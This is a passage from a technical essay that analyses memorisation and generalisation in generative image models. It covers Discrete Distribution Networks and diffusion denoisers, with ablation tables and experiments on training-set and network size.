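The second problem is that the outputs may not be distributed in proportion to the data. For example, if one-dimensional data has two peaks, one with 88% of the data and the other with 12%, a layer with ten outputs spread evenly over the range might place five at each peak. Choosing outputs at random would then take half the samples from the smaller peak.

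Yang addresses both problems with an algorithm called Split-and-Prune. It counts how often each output is the nearest to a training image. When any output's share rises above 2/K or falls below 0.5/K, the algorithm replaces the least-used output with a clone of the most-used one. Each training image then corrects only one of the two copies, so they gradually drift apart and divide the cluster between them.

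In the example, K is 10, so the lower threshold is 5%. Each of the five outputs at the small peak matches 2.4% of the data, so the algorithm removes one. The remaining four match 3% each, which is still below the threshold. The algorithm stops when two outputs are left, each matching 6%. Random choice now draws 20% of its samples from the small peak, which is much closer to the true 12% but still too high.

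With more outputs, the method can fit a distribution closely. Yang used 10,000 outputs, each a single point, to fit a two-dimensional density. Ordinary training gave a poor fit. With Split-and-Prune, the outputs matched the density better than 10,000 fresh samples from it did, because training had adjusted them to 100,000 samples.

### Chain Dropout

The number of possible paths through a DDN far exceeds the number of training images. Over repeated training, the sampler tends to make similar choices for the same image, and the network learns to work only along those paths. Yang calls this a kind of overfitting. To reduce it, Chain Dropout gives each layer a 5% chance of making a random choice instead of the guided one. With 128 layers, there are about six random choices each time an image passes through, and only about one pass in 700 has none. The layers after a random choice therefore learn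 to move an unsuitable picture back towards the target.

Chain Dropout also helps dead outputs, because random selection can pick an output that is never the nearest. On FFHQ, each output gets about seven such corrections per layer in every pass through the data. Yang suggests this is why removing Split-and-Prune did less harm on faces than expected.

### Fewer outputs per layer

Yang measured reconstruction quality with the reconstruction FID (rFID), which is the FID between a set of images and the network's reconstructions of them. rFID compares the two sets as a whole, so swapping the reconstructions of two people would not change it. The difference in rFID between seen and unseen images is therefore only a rough substitute for the train-test gap in reconstruction error.

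All the networks in the table learned from FFHQ. The CelebA faces were new to them.

| Model | FID of generated faces | rFID, FFHQ (training) | rFID, CelebA (unseen) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 512 (default) | 43.1 | 26.0 | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| K = 64 | 47.0 | 32.3 | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| K = 8 | 52.6 | 40.9 | 49.8 | 8.9 |
| K = 2, no Chain Dropout | 66.5 | 38.4 | 70.6 | 32.2 |
| K = 512, no Split-and-Prune | 55.3 | 31.2 | 34.7 | 3.5 |
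| K = 512, no Chain Dropout | 182.3 | 26.5 | 37.4 | 10.9 |
| K = 512, no Learning Residual | 56.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 0.0 |
| K = 512, no Leak Choice | 56.0 | 34.3 | 32.2 | −2.1 |

With Learning Residual, each layer outputs a correction to the previous image instead of a whole new one. Leak Choice adds a few convolutional layers to every output, and their features give the next layer information about which output the sampler chose.

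If all the networks had 128 layers, reducing the outputs per layer from 512 to 64 to 8 shortened the code from 1,152 bits to 768 to 384. Reconstruction got worse at each step for both FFHQ and CelebA, but the gap between the two datasets hardly changed. These three rows therefore provide no evidence that a shorter code leads to more or less memorisation.

At K = 2, the code has 128 bits, a third as many as at K = 8. The network reconstructs CelebA faces much worse than at K = 8, but the training faces slightly better. This would be expected if the weights were supplying information about the training faces. However, Yang trained the K = 2 network without Chain Dropout, because it made the generated images blurrier, so the two networks differ in both code length and training method. A network with K = 8 and no Chain Dropout would show how much of the 32-point difference comes from the shorter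 code.

### CelebA as a test set

Yang takes the CelebA score to indicate how well the network generalises to a test set. But CelebA is a different collection of photographs, so the difference between the two scores reflects both memorisation and the change of source.

The change of source could raise or lower the difference. Photographs in CelebA may differ from FFHQ's in framing, lighting or image processing, and a network trained on FFHQ would handle these differences less well even if it had memorised nothing. But CelebA may also be easier. Yang describes the backgrounds in CelebA-HQ as cleaner and its faces as less varied. Without Leak Choice, the network reconstructed unseen CelebA faces better than the faces it was trained on, which memorisation cannot explain. So a difference of zero does not show that there was no memorisation, and the 7.2 points at the default settings could overstate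 or understate the amount of memorisation.

Holding back some FFHQ faces at random would separate the effect of memorisation from that of the change of source. Suppose the default network again scored 26.0 on its training faces and 33.2 on CelebA. If the held-out FFHQ faces also scored 26.0, the whole difference would come from the change of source. If they scored 33.2, that would point to memorisation instead. A score of 38 would mean that memorisation accounted for a 12-point gap, and that CelebA's easier photographs had reduced it by about 5 points. All three sets would need the same number of images, since FID depends on sample size. Measuring the squared error of each image would give the train-test gap directly.

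Comparisons between rows are more informative, because the two datasets stay the same. Removing Chain Dropout hardly changed the score on training faces (26.0 to 26.5) but worsened the score on CelebA from 33.2 to 37.4. Removing Leak Choice made the score on training faces 8.3 points worse and the score on CelebA 1 point better. The extra layers in Leak Choice may therefore store information that is useful only for FFHQ. This information could be about individual faces or about the style of the whole collection, and we could only tell which by testing on held-out FFHQ images.

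A second collection has the advantage of being less likely to contain copies of the training photographs. In the Hacker News thread *I invented a new generative model and got accepted to ICLR*, a reader noticed that a DDN had put a patch of red in the right part of a picture it was generating from partial information, and asked whether test data had leaked into training. Yang, posting as diyer22, replied that it was a coincidence, because the guiding images came from CelebA and the network had been trained only on FFHQ.

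### Good reconstruction with bad generation

Removing Chain Dropout barely changes how well the default network reconstructs training faces and makes its reconstructions of CelebA faces only slightly worse. But the FID of its generated faces rises from 43.1 to 182.3.

The reason is probably that reconstruction selects a good image at every layer. If one layer produces 500 bad images and 12 good ones, the sampler picks a good one, and the next layer receives an input much like those it had in training. Random choice can pick a bad one, and after two or three layers it has probably reached a combination of choices that no training image uses. Without Chain Dropout, the later layers have not been trained to handle such an input, and errors can build up through the rest of the network.

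Split-and-Prune can't solve this problem alone, because it counts how often each output wins within its own layer, regardless of the choices made in earlier layers. Suppose a network has two layers of two outputs, and half the training faces use output 1 in both layers while the other half use output 2 in both. Every output then wins exactly half the time, so nothing is split or pruned. But choosing outputs at random produces the combinations 1-2 and 2-1 half the time, and no training face uses either.

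In an early version of the paper, Yang suggested training another network to choose the outputs. Other generators with discrete codes already work this way. *Deconstructing Generative Diversity* (2025) describes three kinds, which predict the symbols one after another, fill in masked symbols, or recover the code from noise. A network of the first kind could learn that output 2 never follows output 1. It could also memorise the 70,000 training codes, so it would need its own test on held-out images.

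diyer22 also says that DDNs inherently avoid mode collapse, the failure in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images. The loss does support this up to a point, since every training image pulls some output towards itself, as in GLO. But how often random choice then produces each kind of image is a separate matter.

### Samples from faces and from CIFAR-10

The default network generates faces with an FID of 35.4 when trained on CelebA-HQ and 43.1 when trained on FFHQ. Yang attributes the difference to CelebA-HQ's cleaner backgrounds and less varied faces. This is plausible, but CelebA-HQ also has only 30,000 images, so the network has more than twice as many parameters per image as it does with FFHQ. Training on 30,000 randomly chosen FFHQ faces would show whether the number of images matters.

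On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the FID was 52.0. The network had 74 million parameters, with K and L both set to 64. Its code is only 384 bits long, but CIFAR-10 pictures are small, so it has about one bit for every 8 colour values, compared with one for every 11 in the FFHQ model. It also has slightly more parameters per training image than the FFHQ model. The worse score therefore can't be explained by fewer bits per colour value or fewer parameters per training image. The variety of the data is a more likely cause, although FIDs from such different datasets are only roughly comparable.

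Yang's comparison table puts the DDN ahead of a VAE (FID 106.7) and VQ-VAE, its discrete-code version (117.4), but behind DCGAN (37.1). An earlier version of the table also included BigGAN (14.1) and a diffusion model (3.2). The published code reproduces the DDN's score. DIYer22's *Discrete Distribution Networks* gives an FID of 51.856 for 50,000 generated images.

The reviews that Yang quotes focus on the originality of the idea. One, on the project page, calls the method "novel and elegant" (Yang, 2025). When a forum reader complained about the lack of comparisons with other methods, diyer22 pointed to the table and to another reviewer's argument that nobody else was likely to have come up with the approach. In the same discussion, in October 2025, Yang said that the first version had taken less than three months, almost entirely alone, and that its results were far from the best available.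 Yang aimed to scale the method up next, and a rough prototype already combined it with a language model. Another developer, lucidrains, independently implemented the method in *Discrete Distribution Network* and proposes a variant of Split-and-Prune that replaces a removed output with a mixture of the top two.

### Why the faces lack fine detail

Yang lists two limitations that affect detail: K^L outputs are too few to represent complex data, and strong compression and squared error may lose high frequencies, which makes the images look blurred. Yang does not list weight capacity, but the ablations give some reason to suspect that it is also a limitation.

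A network with enough capacity and training could reproduce most training faces sharply, even from a short code. Squared error is lowest when the output is the average of all the images that share a path, but after a few layers most training faces could have a path to themselves, and that average would be the face itself. The default network's rFID of 26.0 on its own training set therefore suggests that something other than the short code limits its reconstructions.

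Chain Dropout is one possible cause, because about one correction in twenty pulls an output towards an image that the sampler did not match to it. But removing it at K = 512 made the training score slightly worse, so it can't be the main cause. The network's arrangement clearly matters, since without Learning Residual the score on training faces rises to 40.2 at the same K, about as bad as with only eight outputs per layer. Yang attributes this to having only two convolutional layers between one choice and the next, too few to redraw the whole face each time. Squared error may also contribute, because it provides little gradient for learning weak frequencies.

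Everything specific to an unseen face has to come from the code, and 1,152 bits can't describe every strand of hair. The steady loss of quality as K falls fits this explanation. But each output has its own weights, so lowering K also makes the network smaller. The network may also not make full use of its bits, because the sampler takes the nearest image at each layer, which may not lead to the nearest final image.

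A design that Yang used for MNIST could separate code length from weight capacity. All its layers share the same weights, so adding layers makes the code longer without adding parameters. Widening the network while keeping K and L fixed would add parameters without making the code longer.

Yang proposes an adversarial loss to restore high frequencies. This could sharpen the pictures without lengthening the code, but some of the added texture would be plausible without matching the photograph. Yang also proposes dividing each picture into N patches and choosing the best of K versions for each patch separately, which raises the number of possible outputs to K^(N·L). With 16 patches, the code for a face would grow from 1,152 bits to 18,432, less than a fifth of the uncompressed size. Reconstruction should improve a good deal, but random generation might well get worse, because independent choices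 for neighbouring patches could give a face mismatched eyes.

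## Diffusion models as the training set grows from one image to 100,000

A Discrete Distribution Network gets information about its target from a code of fixed length. The denoiser in a diffusion model gets this information from a noisy copy of the target, and the amount of noise determines how much is left. Anything else the denoiser restores must come from its weights, so comparing its errors on seen and unseen images again tests for memorisation.

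### Reconstruction from a damaged copy

To train a denoiser f, the training program adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of each clean training image x, which gives a noisy copy y. It then adjusts f to reduce the average of ‖x − f(y)‖².

Noise hides the weak components of an image first. If a component is Gaussian with variance v, the damaged copy carries ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits about it. The toy images from the first section had variances of 16, 4 and 1 in their coarse, middle and fine bands. Noise with σ = 1 leaves about 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5 bits about them. Noise with σ = 4 leaves only about 0.5, 0.16 and 0.04 bits, so the copy contains a little coarse information and almost no detail.

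A denoiser trained at many noise levels can also generate new images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, use the relation

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x|y] − y) / σ².

Here p_σ is the probability density of noisy images, and E[x|y], the output of an ideal denoiser, is the average of the clean images x that could have produced the noisy image y. The left side, called the score, is the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Moving a noisy image towards the denoiser's estimate therefore makes it more probable. Their sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly moves 1% of the way towards the current estimate and adds a little fresh noise. It stops when the remaining noise falls below 0.05, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

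### The best denoiser for a finite training set

Suppose the training set contains n images and each is equally likely to be the source of y. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y came from xᵢ is proportional to the probability of the noise that would turn xᵢ into y. For Gaussian noise, that is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). Squared error is lowest when the output is the average of the possible originals, so the best denoiser is

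f*(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

If a training set has two one-pixel "images", +1 and −1, then a noisy input of 0.2 is at squared distances of 0.64 and 1.44 from them.

| σ | Weight on +1 | Weight on −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.197 |
| 0.2 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.9999 |

At σ = 1 the output is an average of the two training images and matches neither. It is close to the input only by coincidence, since at σ = 2 the output would be 0.05. At σ = 0.2 the output is almost an exact copy of the training image at +1. A sampler that uses this denoiser lowers the noise step by step, so it must end at +1 or −1.

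With real pictures, the switch from averaging to copying happens at much higher noise, because the squared distances add up over thousands of pixels. If two pictures of 80 by 80 pixels differ by 0.2 per pixel (root mean square), the squared distance between them is 256. When y is a copy of the first picture with noise of σ = 1 added, the first picture typically gets about e¹²⁸ times the weight of the second. A person would see only static in y, but the best denoiser for this training set would return the first picture.

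A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore only copy its training images. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) write in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* that each training image pulls the noisy image towards itself, and that a model can produce something new only because it fails to reach this minimum. A network may fail because it has too few parameters or too little training time, but the size of the training set also matters.

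### Denoising error on faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues increased the training set tenfold at a time, from 1 image to 100,000, and kept the network the same. They used a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the picture in stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of equal size. They trained it on CelebA faces reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, with noise levels from 0 to 1, and didn't give the network each picture's noise level.

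They measured error by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel and R is the difference between the brightest and darkest possible values. A rise of 10 points means a tenth of the squared error. They put the noise on the same scale, so with R = 1 a noise level of σ = 1 corresponds to an input PSNR of 0, and σ = 0.1 to 20.

With 1 or 10 training images, the PSNR on those images rose in step with the input PSNR. On test images, it was poor and hardly changed with the noise level. Copying would produce this pattern, because a network that always returns a stored face does no better on a different face when the input is less noisy.

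As the training set grew, PSNR generally fell on training images and rose on test images. At 1,000 images, the test PSNR began to improve at low noise, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues take as the start of the transition to generalisation. At 100,000 images, the training and test PSNR were essentially the same at every noise level.

A rough capacity estimate fits this range. The network could store about 27 million bits if it held 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity measured in language models. With 1,000 training images, that is 27,000 bits per image, about half the size of an uncompressed greyscale picture. With 100,000, it is about 270 bits per image, or 0.5% of the uncompressed size. The language-model figure may not apply to a U-Net, but even several times this capacity would not be enough to store 100,000 faces in detail.

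In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler network, a two-layer denoiser trained on data from well-separated Gaussian clusters. They proved that its weights store the raw training examples when it memorises and capture local statistics of the data when it generalises.

### Two networks with no training images in common

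Equal average errors leave open whether the network would have learned something different from other photographs of the same kind. To find out, Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran a stronger test:

1. Remove near-duplicates, defined as pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95. (Cosine similarity treats each picture as a list of numbers and is 1 when two lists are proportional.)
2. Draw two training sets of N images with no image in common.
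3. Train the same kind of network on each set.
4. Give both networks the same starting noise and generate an image from each.
5. Compare the two images with each other, and each one with the closest image in its own training set.

With up to 100 faces per set, each network produced near-copies of its own training images, so the two networks generated different people. With 1,000 faces, the outputs still resembled particular training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces, which did not resemble even the closest training images.

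If either network had copied this shared face from its own training set, the other's training set would have needed a very similar photograph. The agreement is therefore good evidence that both learned the face from regularities in the whole collection. From some starting noise, however, the two samplers diverged about halfway through and ended with different faces.

The test also removes only near-identical pictures, not different photographs of the same person. CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person on average, so many people probably appear in both sets. If both networks had learned a particular celebrity's face, this would look like agreement, much as a comparison of training and validation images could fail to detect that a network had learned the Eiffel Tower.

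Kadkhodaie and colleagues got similar results when they repeated both tests on LSUN bedrooms at 80 by 80 pixels. At 100,000 images, the training and test errors were again almost the same. With 100 images, the generated bedrooms combined patches from several training pictures. The researchers also trained a smaller network of a different design, with 700,000 parameters, separately on two sets of 20,000 bedrooms at 32 by 32 pixels. The two trained versions also produced nearly identical outputs, so the result does not depend on faces or on the U-Net.

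### What the denoiser keeps and what it drops

No network could learn an arbitrary distribution over 6,400 pixels from 100,000 examples. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for the assumptions that make it possible by measuring how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. Their networks contain no additive constants, so around any noisy image y the output can be written as

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ.

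The patterns eₖ, each the same size as the image, form a basis. The inner product ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is the strength of pattern k in the noisy image y, and the shrinkage factor λₖ determines how much of that pattern the denoiser keeps. Both the patterns and the factors change with y.

If the strength of pattern k in the clean image is cₖ, the factor with the least expected error is

λₖ = cₖ² / (cₖ² + σ²).

When the noise variance σ² is 4, the denoiser multiplies patterns with squared strengths of 16, 4 and 1 by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. When σ² falls to 0.25, these factors rise to 0.98, 0.94 and 0.80. The denoiser keeps patterns stronger than the noise and suppresses weaker ones, because keeping a weak pattern would let in more noise than image. The total error is within a factor of two of the sum, over all patterns, of the smaller of cₖ² and σ². This resembles the earlier rule for dividing bits, in which components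 weaker than D got none.

The total is small if a few strong patterns can describe the picture. Ordinary waves describe edges poorly because many frequencies have to line up there. In the U-Net trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled the smooth areas between them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call these patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Higher-frequency waves had smaller shrinkage factors, so the denoiser lost fine texture first.

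This strategy can be tested on artificial pictures of smooth regions with smooth borders, because mathematicians have worked out the best achievable rate of improvement for such pictures. As the noise gets small, output PSNR can rise by at most α/(α + 1) points for each point of input PSNR, where α measures the smoothness. Networks trained on 100,000 of these pictures came close to this limit.

Transformers don't seem to need the same basis to generalise. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared a U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which divides a picture into small units and calculates how much each should influence the others. Both had small train-test gaps when trained on 100,000 images, and the transformer's gap was clearly smaller at 1,000 and 10,000. But the transformer's response patterns were sparse and irregular,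 with no waves following the contours of the image. As the training set grew, each unit drew more on its neighbours. Restricting the first six layers to nearby units shrank the gap on all six datasets, so local processing may be the more general explanation.

That preference for nearby pixels may come from the training images. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show that the best linear denoiser has a similar preference, although it has no convolutional layers, and they trace this to correlations between pixels in the data. Architecture still matters in at least one case. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every face in the same random way, the network denoised the faces much worse, although this lost no information. A linear denoiser would be unaffected, because the shuffling only relabels the pixels.

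### Blurry estimates and blurry samples

At high noise, a good denoiser has to return a blurred image, because thousands of different faces could have produced the same noisy picture and the best estimate is their average. A sharp estimate would show one particular face, which the input does not contain enough information to identify.

The finished sample can still be sharp. As the sampler lowers the noise, it settles on one head position, then on one set of features, and fewer faces remain possible. Finer patterns become stronger than the noise, and the denoiser starts to keep them. Blur in the finished picture therefore points to a fault in the later, low-noise steps or a sampler that stops too early.

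Too few training images can cause such a fault. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, analyse a linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of its training images. It multiplies a component of variance v by v/(v + σ²). When it has to estimate the covariance from n images, it behaves on average as if the noise variance were not σ² but a larger number κ, given by

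κ − σ² = (κ/n) Σₖ vₖ / (vₖ + κ).

For 1,000 components of variance 1, with 1,000 training images and noise variance σ² = 0.01, the effective noise variance κ is about 0.105. The denoiser therefore acts as if there were ten times as much noise, and keeps 90% of each component instead of 99%. With 100,000 images, κ falls to 0.0101 and the effect almost vanishes. The effect is strongest for weak components, which in photographs are the fine details.

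Wang and colleagues then trained U-Nets on between 300 and 30,000 images from several datasets, including FFHQ faces at 64 by 64 pixels. With 1,000 faces or fewer, the networks mostly copied training images. With 3,000, they generated new faces, but these looked like the average face, with smooth skin and plain backgrounds, and the weaker components of the generated images had too little variance. With about 30,000, the variances matched those of the data. The blur at intermediate sizes resembles the drop in quality that others measured in GANs and ImageNet diffusion models just after copying stopped.

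### Training on noisy targets

Shah and colleagues showed how memorisation affects the estimates at high noise by giving the same very noisy pictures to a model trained on 52,000 images and to one trained on 300. The first model returned blurry estimates, as it should, while the second returned sharp, specific pictures even though the input contained almost no information about them.

Shah and colleagues argue that memorisation is useful only at low noise. If a training set has only one picture of a rare kind, a model can't reproduce that kind's fine features without retaining something from the picture. Under heavy noise, rare kinds become indistinguishable from common ones, so the model gains little by memorising them. But a model mostly settles an image's layout and identity at high noise, so if it memorises there, it will produce whole copies.

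Their method, a form of ambient diffusion, treats the two ranges of noise differently. It works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold noise level and make one noisy copy of each training image at that level. The noise in this copy stays the same throughout training.
2. Below the threshold, train as usual on the clean images.
3. Above it, use only the noisy copies. Add more noise to a copy, and train the network to recover the copy instead of the clean original.

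In the third step, the network still outputs an estimate of the clean image. The loss combines this estimate with the noisier input, in proportions that depend on the two noise levels, to predict the less noisy copy. With unlimited data, the network would learn the same function as in ordinary training. With limited data, the most it can memorise at high noise is the set of noisy copies, which don't contain enough information to recover the originals. Random noise also can't be compressed, so memorising the copies takes up more of the capacity of the network's weights than memorising clean pictures would.

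The table shows results for two datasets, CIFAR-10 and FFHQ. A generated image is a near-copy if the similarity between its DINOv2 features and those of at least one training image is above 0.95 for CIFAR-10 or 0.9 for FFHQ.

| Training images | FID, standard | FID, ambient | Near-copies, standard | Near-copies, ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 56.6% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 43.4% | 26.3% |
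| CIFAR-10, 3,000 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| FFHQ, 300 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 47.9% | 29.9% |
| FFHQ, 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| FFHQ, 3,000 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With 300 or 1,000 images, the method reduced copying substantially, and FID was about the same or slightly better. With 3,000 images, there was little copying to reduce. On CIFAR-10, standard training had a worse FID with 3,000 images than with 1,000, though copying almost disappeared over the same range. On FFHQ, the FID kept improving.

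Training only on noisy images, at every noise level, also reduced copying but lowered image quality. With 1,000 FFHQ faces, 6.5% of the generated images were near-copies and the FID was 25.6. The clean images used at low noise are therefore important for detail, and Shah and colleagues say their model may copy details from them. A similarity score for the whole picture could miss such local copying. Shah and colleagues also tuned the threshold for each comparison, and they offer no privacy guarantee.

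### Errors that both networks share

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as low model variance, meaning that the learned function hardly depends on which images the training set contains. Model bias is the error that remains however many images the network is trained on. Bias can be present even when training and test errors are equal and two networks agree, because a network that always returned the average face would pass both tests.

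The quality of the samples suggests that the bias on faces is moderate, but nobody knows the ideal denoiser for photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore trained a network on 100,000 pictures of a plain disk that varied only in the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and in the brightness of the background. At low noise, the ideal denoiser keeps the five patterns that correspond to these changes and removes everything else. The network kept all five, but it also kept wave patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background, which let noise through. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell.

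A second network trained on other disks would very likely make the same mistake, because the mistake comes from how the network works and not from particular pictures. The rearranged faces are another example. Trained on 100,000 of them, the network still performed far worse than it did on ordinary faces.

### Closer tests of the agreement

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, extended the comparison from generated images to probabilities. They modified a denoiser so that it also computes the log-probability of any picture, and trained it on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Two networks trained on sets with no image in common gave nearly identical log-probabilities for each picture. This is a broader test than comparing samples because it also covers pictures that the sampler might rarely produce, although the two networks could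 still share a bias.

Some of the agreement between the networks requires only the mean and covariance of the training images, which are almost the same in two large random samples of faces. Wang and colleagues found that a linear denoiser using only these statistics turns a given starting noise into a picture visibly similar to the one a deep network produces. When they split the data so that the halves differed in mean or variance, the networks agreed much less. Similar images from two networks are therefore weak evidence that both have learned anything beyond the mean and covariance.

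Fine detail converged more slowly. As the training set grew from 3,000 to 30,000 images, agreement improved mostly in the strongest components and stayed the same or fell in the middle and weak ones. This is consistent with the matching errors reported by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, because weak components contribute little to an average squared error. But it suggests that the average is a poor measure of how closely two networks match in hair or skin texture.

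Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the agreement using two other training objectives. They also added small amounts of noise to real faces, denoised them with two networks each trained on 100,000 faces, and compared the directions in which the networks changed the images. The directions were very similar at a noise level of σ = 1, but at σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity was only 0.55. At noise levels below 0.05, denoising moved the image further from the clean original.

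This is probably not memorisation, because the 100,000-image network had similar errors on training and test images. Noise of 0.001 is also only about a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image, and a network trained on noise from 0 to 1 gets few training examples with so little noise. The two networks' outputs still looked alike.

By contrast, a network trained on ten faces had clearly stored them. Pavlova and Wei added noise to a picture, denoised it, then added noise to the result and denoised it again. For unseen faces, the first output was very different from the original, but the second was almost the same as the first. The network had apparently replaced each unseen face with a training face, then reproduced that training face the second time. With 100,000 training images, the two outputs differed much more.

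A network's output can also come to depend on its particular training images while test error is still falling. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. At first the networks produced increasingly similar faces from the same noise. Well before test error reached its minimum, the faces began to differ more, and each network's output became closer to its own training images. Fewer than one generated image in a thousand counted as a copy under the one-third distance rule that Pai and colleagues also use.

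To find the cause, they trained denoisers on artificial sequences of symbols with several levels of structure, for which they could calculate the ideal output exactly. The networks learned short-range patterns first, and in much the same way from any sample. When there were too few data to determine the next level, the networks approximated it in a way that depended on their own training sequences, which still lowered the test error. This biased phase was wide with 5,000 sequences, narrower with 12,000 and negligible with 70,000.

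## Diffusion models of different sizes on the same images

A network of fixed size copies less and generalises more as its training set grows. If this happens because the network lacks the capacity to memorise more images, a larger network should be able to copy a larger training set. Researchers can test this by training networks of different sizes on the same images.

### The capacity explanation

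The best denoiser for a finite training set only copies it. According to the capacity explanation, diffusion models fall short of that denoiser because their networks are too small to store the training images. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of this view in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize*. In their experiments, copying stopped abruptly once the number of training images somewhat exceeded the network's capacity. They concluded that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive in diffusion models. Classifiers, by contrast, can fit every training example and still do well on new ones.

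Yoon and colleagues introduced the one-third distance rule for counting copies, whose threshold agreed with human judgement. They also suggested that a single model could copy images of some classes while generalising on others.

Ye et al. (2026) give the explanation some theoretical support in *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*. They prove that a network must grow with the number of training images to represent the copying denoiser, while a smaller network can represent the denoiser for the true distribution. They also develop a weight-pruning method for diffusion transformers that reduces memorisation and maintains image quality.

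The explanation contains two separate claims. There is strong evidence that larger networks can copy larger training sets. It is harder to establish that diffusion models generalise because they lack capacity, partly because very large models also generalise for a while before they start to copy (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025, *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*).

### How many images a model can copy

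In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) began with EDM, a widely used diffusion model. Trained in the usual way on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, it produced no copies of them. With 10,000 or 20,000 images it produced almost none, but with 5,000 or 2,000 it copied noticeably.

To compare models, they defined effective model memorisation (EMM) as the largest training set that a model still copies almost completely:

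EMM = the largest N for which the expected memorised fraction is at least 1 − ζ.

They set ζ to 0.1, so at least 90% of the generated images had to be copies. To estimate the EMM, they trained the same model on sets of increasing size, generated 10,000 images from each trained model and applied the one-third rule. They then interpolated between the last set with more than 90% copies and the first with fewer. They trained each model for 40,000 passes through the data, ten times as many as usual.

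The basic model is a U-Net with a width of 128 and two blocks of layers at each resolution. Width determines the number of filters in each layer. Each of the other rows in the table describes a version with one change to the basic model or its images.

| Model and images | EMM on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Basic model, 32 by 32 pixels | about 1,000 |
| Width 320 | about 5,000 |
| 12 blocks per resolution | between 1,000 and 2,000 |
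| Images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels | slightly over 4,000 |
| Images reduced to 8 by 8 pixels | about 8,000 |
| 1,000 random labels | at least 5,000 |

The results for width fit the capacity explanation well. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the network of width 320 has about six times as many as the basic one, and it can copy four or five times as many images. The first reduction in image size also fits, since a picture of 16 by 16 pixels has a quarter as many pixels as one of 32 by 32, and the network can copy about four times as many of them. Reducing the pictures to 8 by 8 pixels only doubles the number again, perhaps because small pictures have less redundancy for a network to exploit.

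Depth fits this pattern less well, because EMM rose as the number of blocks went from two to six, then fell. The network with 12 blocks has 138 million parameters, about 63% of the 219 million in the network of width 320, but it can copy less than half as many images. Gu and colleagues warn that even deeper networks may fail to train properly, so the 12-block network may have had capacity that training didn't use.

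EMM also depends on training and design choices that barely change the number of parameters. With 1,000 training images, 92% of the images generated by the basic model were copies. Strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, cut this to 14%. For NCSN++, a related U-Net design, the figure was only about 45%. The basic model still produced more than 90% copies with a single shortcut between layers, provided that the shortcut connected layers at the full 32 by 32 resolution. So EMM measures what a network copies after a particular kind of training, and the network's storage limit could be higher.

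Gu and colleagues also varied the number of trainable weights in a single pretrained model, Stable Diffusion, which they fine-tuned on 400 photographs with the class name in each prompt. One method, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, whose number grows with a setting called the rank. None of the generated images were copies at rank 16, 5% were at rank 256, and 9% were at rank 1,024. When they fine-tuned all the weights of the denoiser, 47% were copies. The model and the photographs stayed the same, so this is good evidence that more trainable weights lead to more copying.

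### Random labels

Many diffusion models receive a label, such as "dog" or "ship", along with the noisy image. Gu and colleagues found that adding CIFAR-10's ten class labels increased copying. Random labels led to a similar level of copying, contrary to their initial hypothesis that the real labels increased it by providing information about the images.

Copying increased with the number of random labels. With 5,000 training images, the memorised fraction was about 10% when all the images had the same label and over 90% when there were 1,000 random labels. Gu and colleagues then gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label and trained EDM for 12,000 passes. More than 65% of the generated images were copies, compared with none after the same training without labels.

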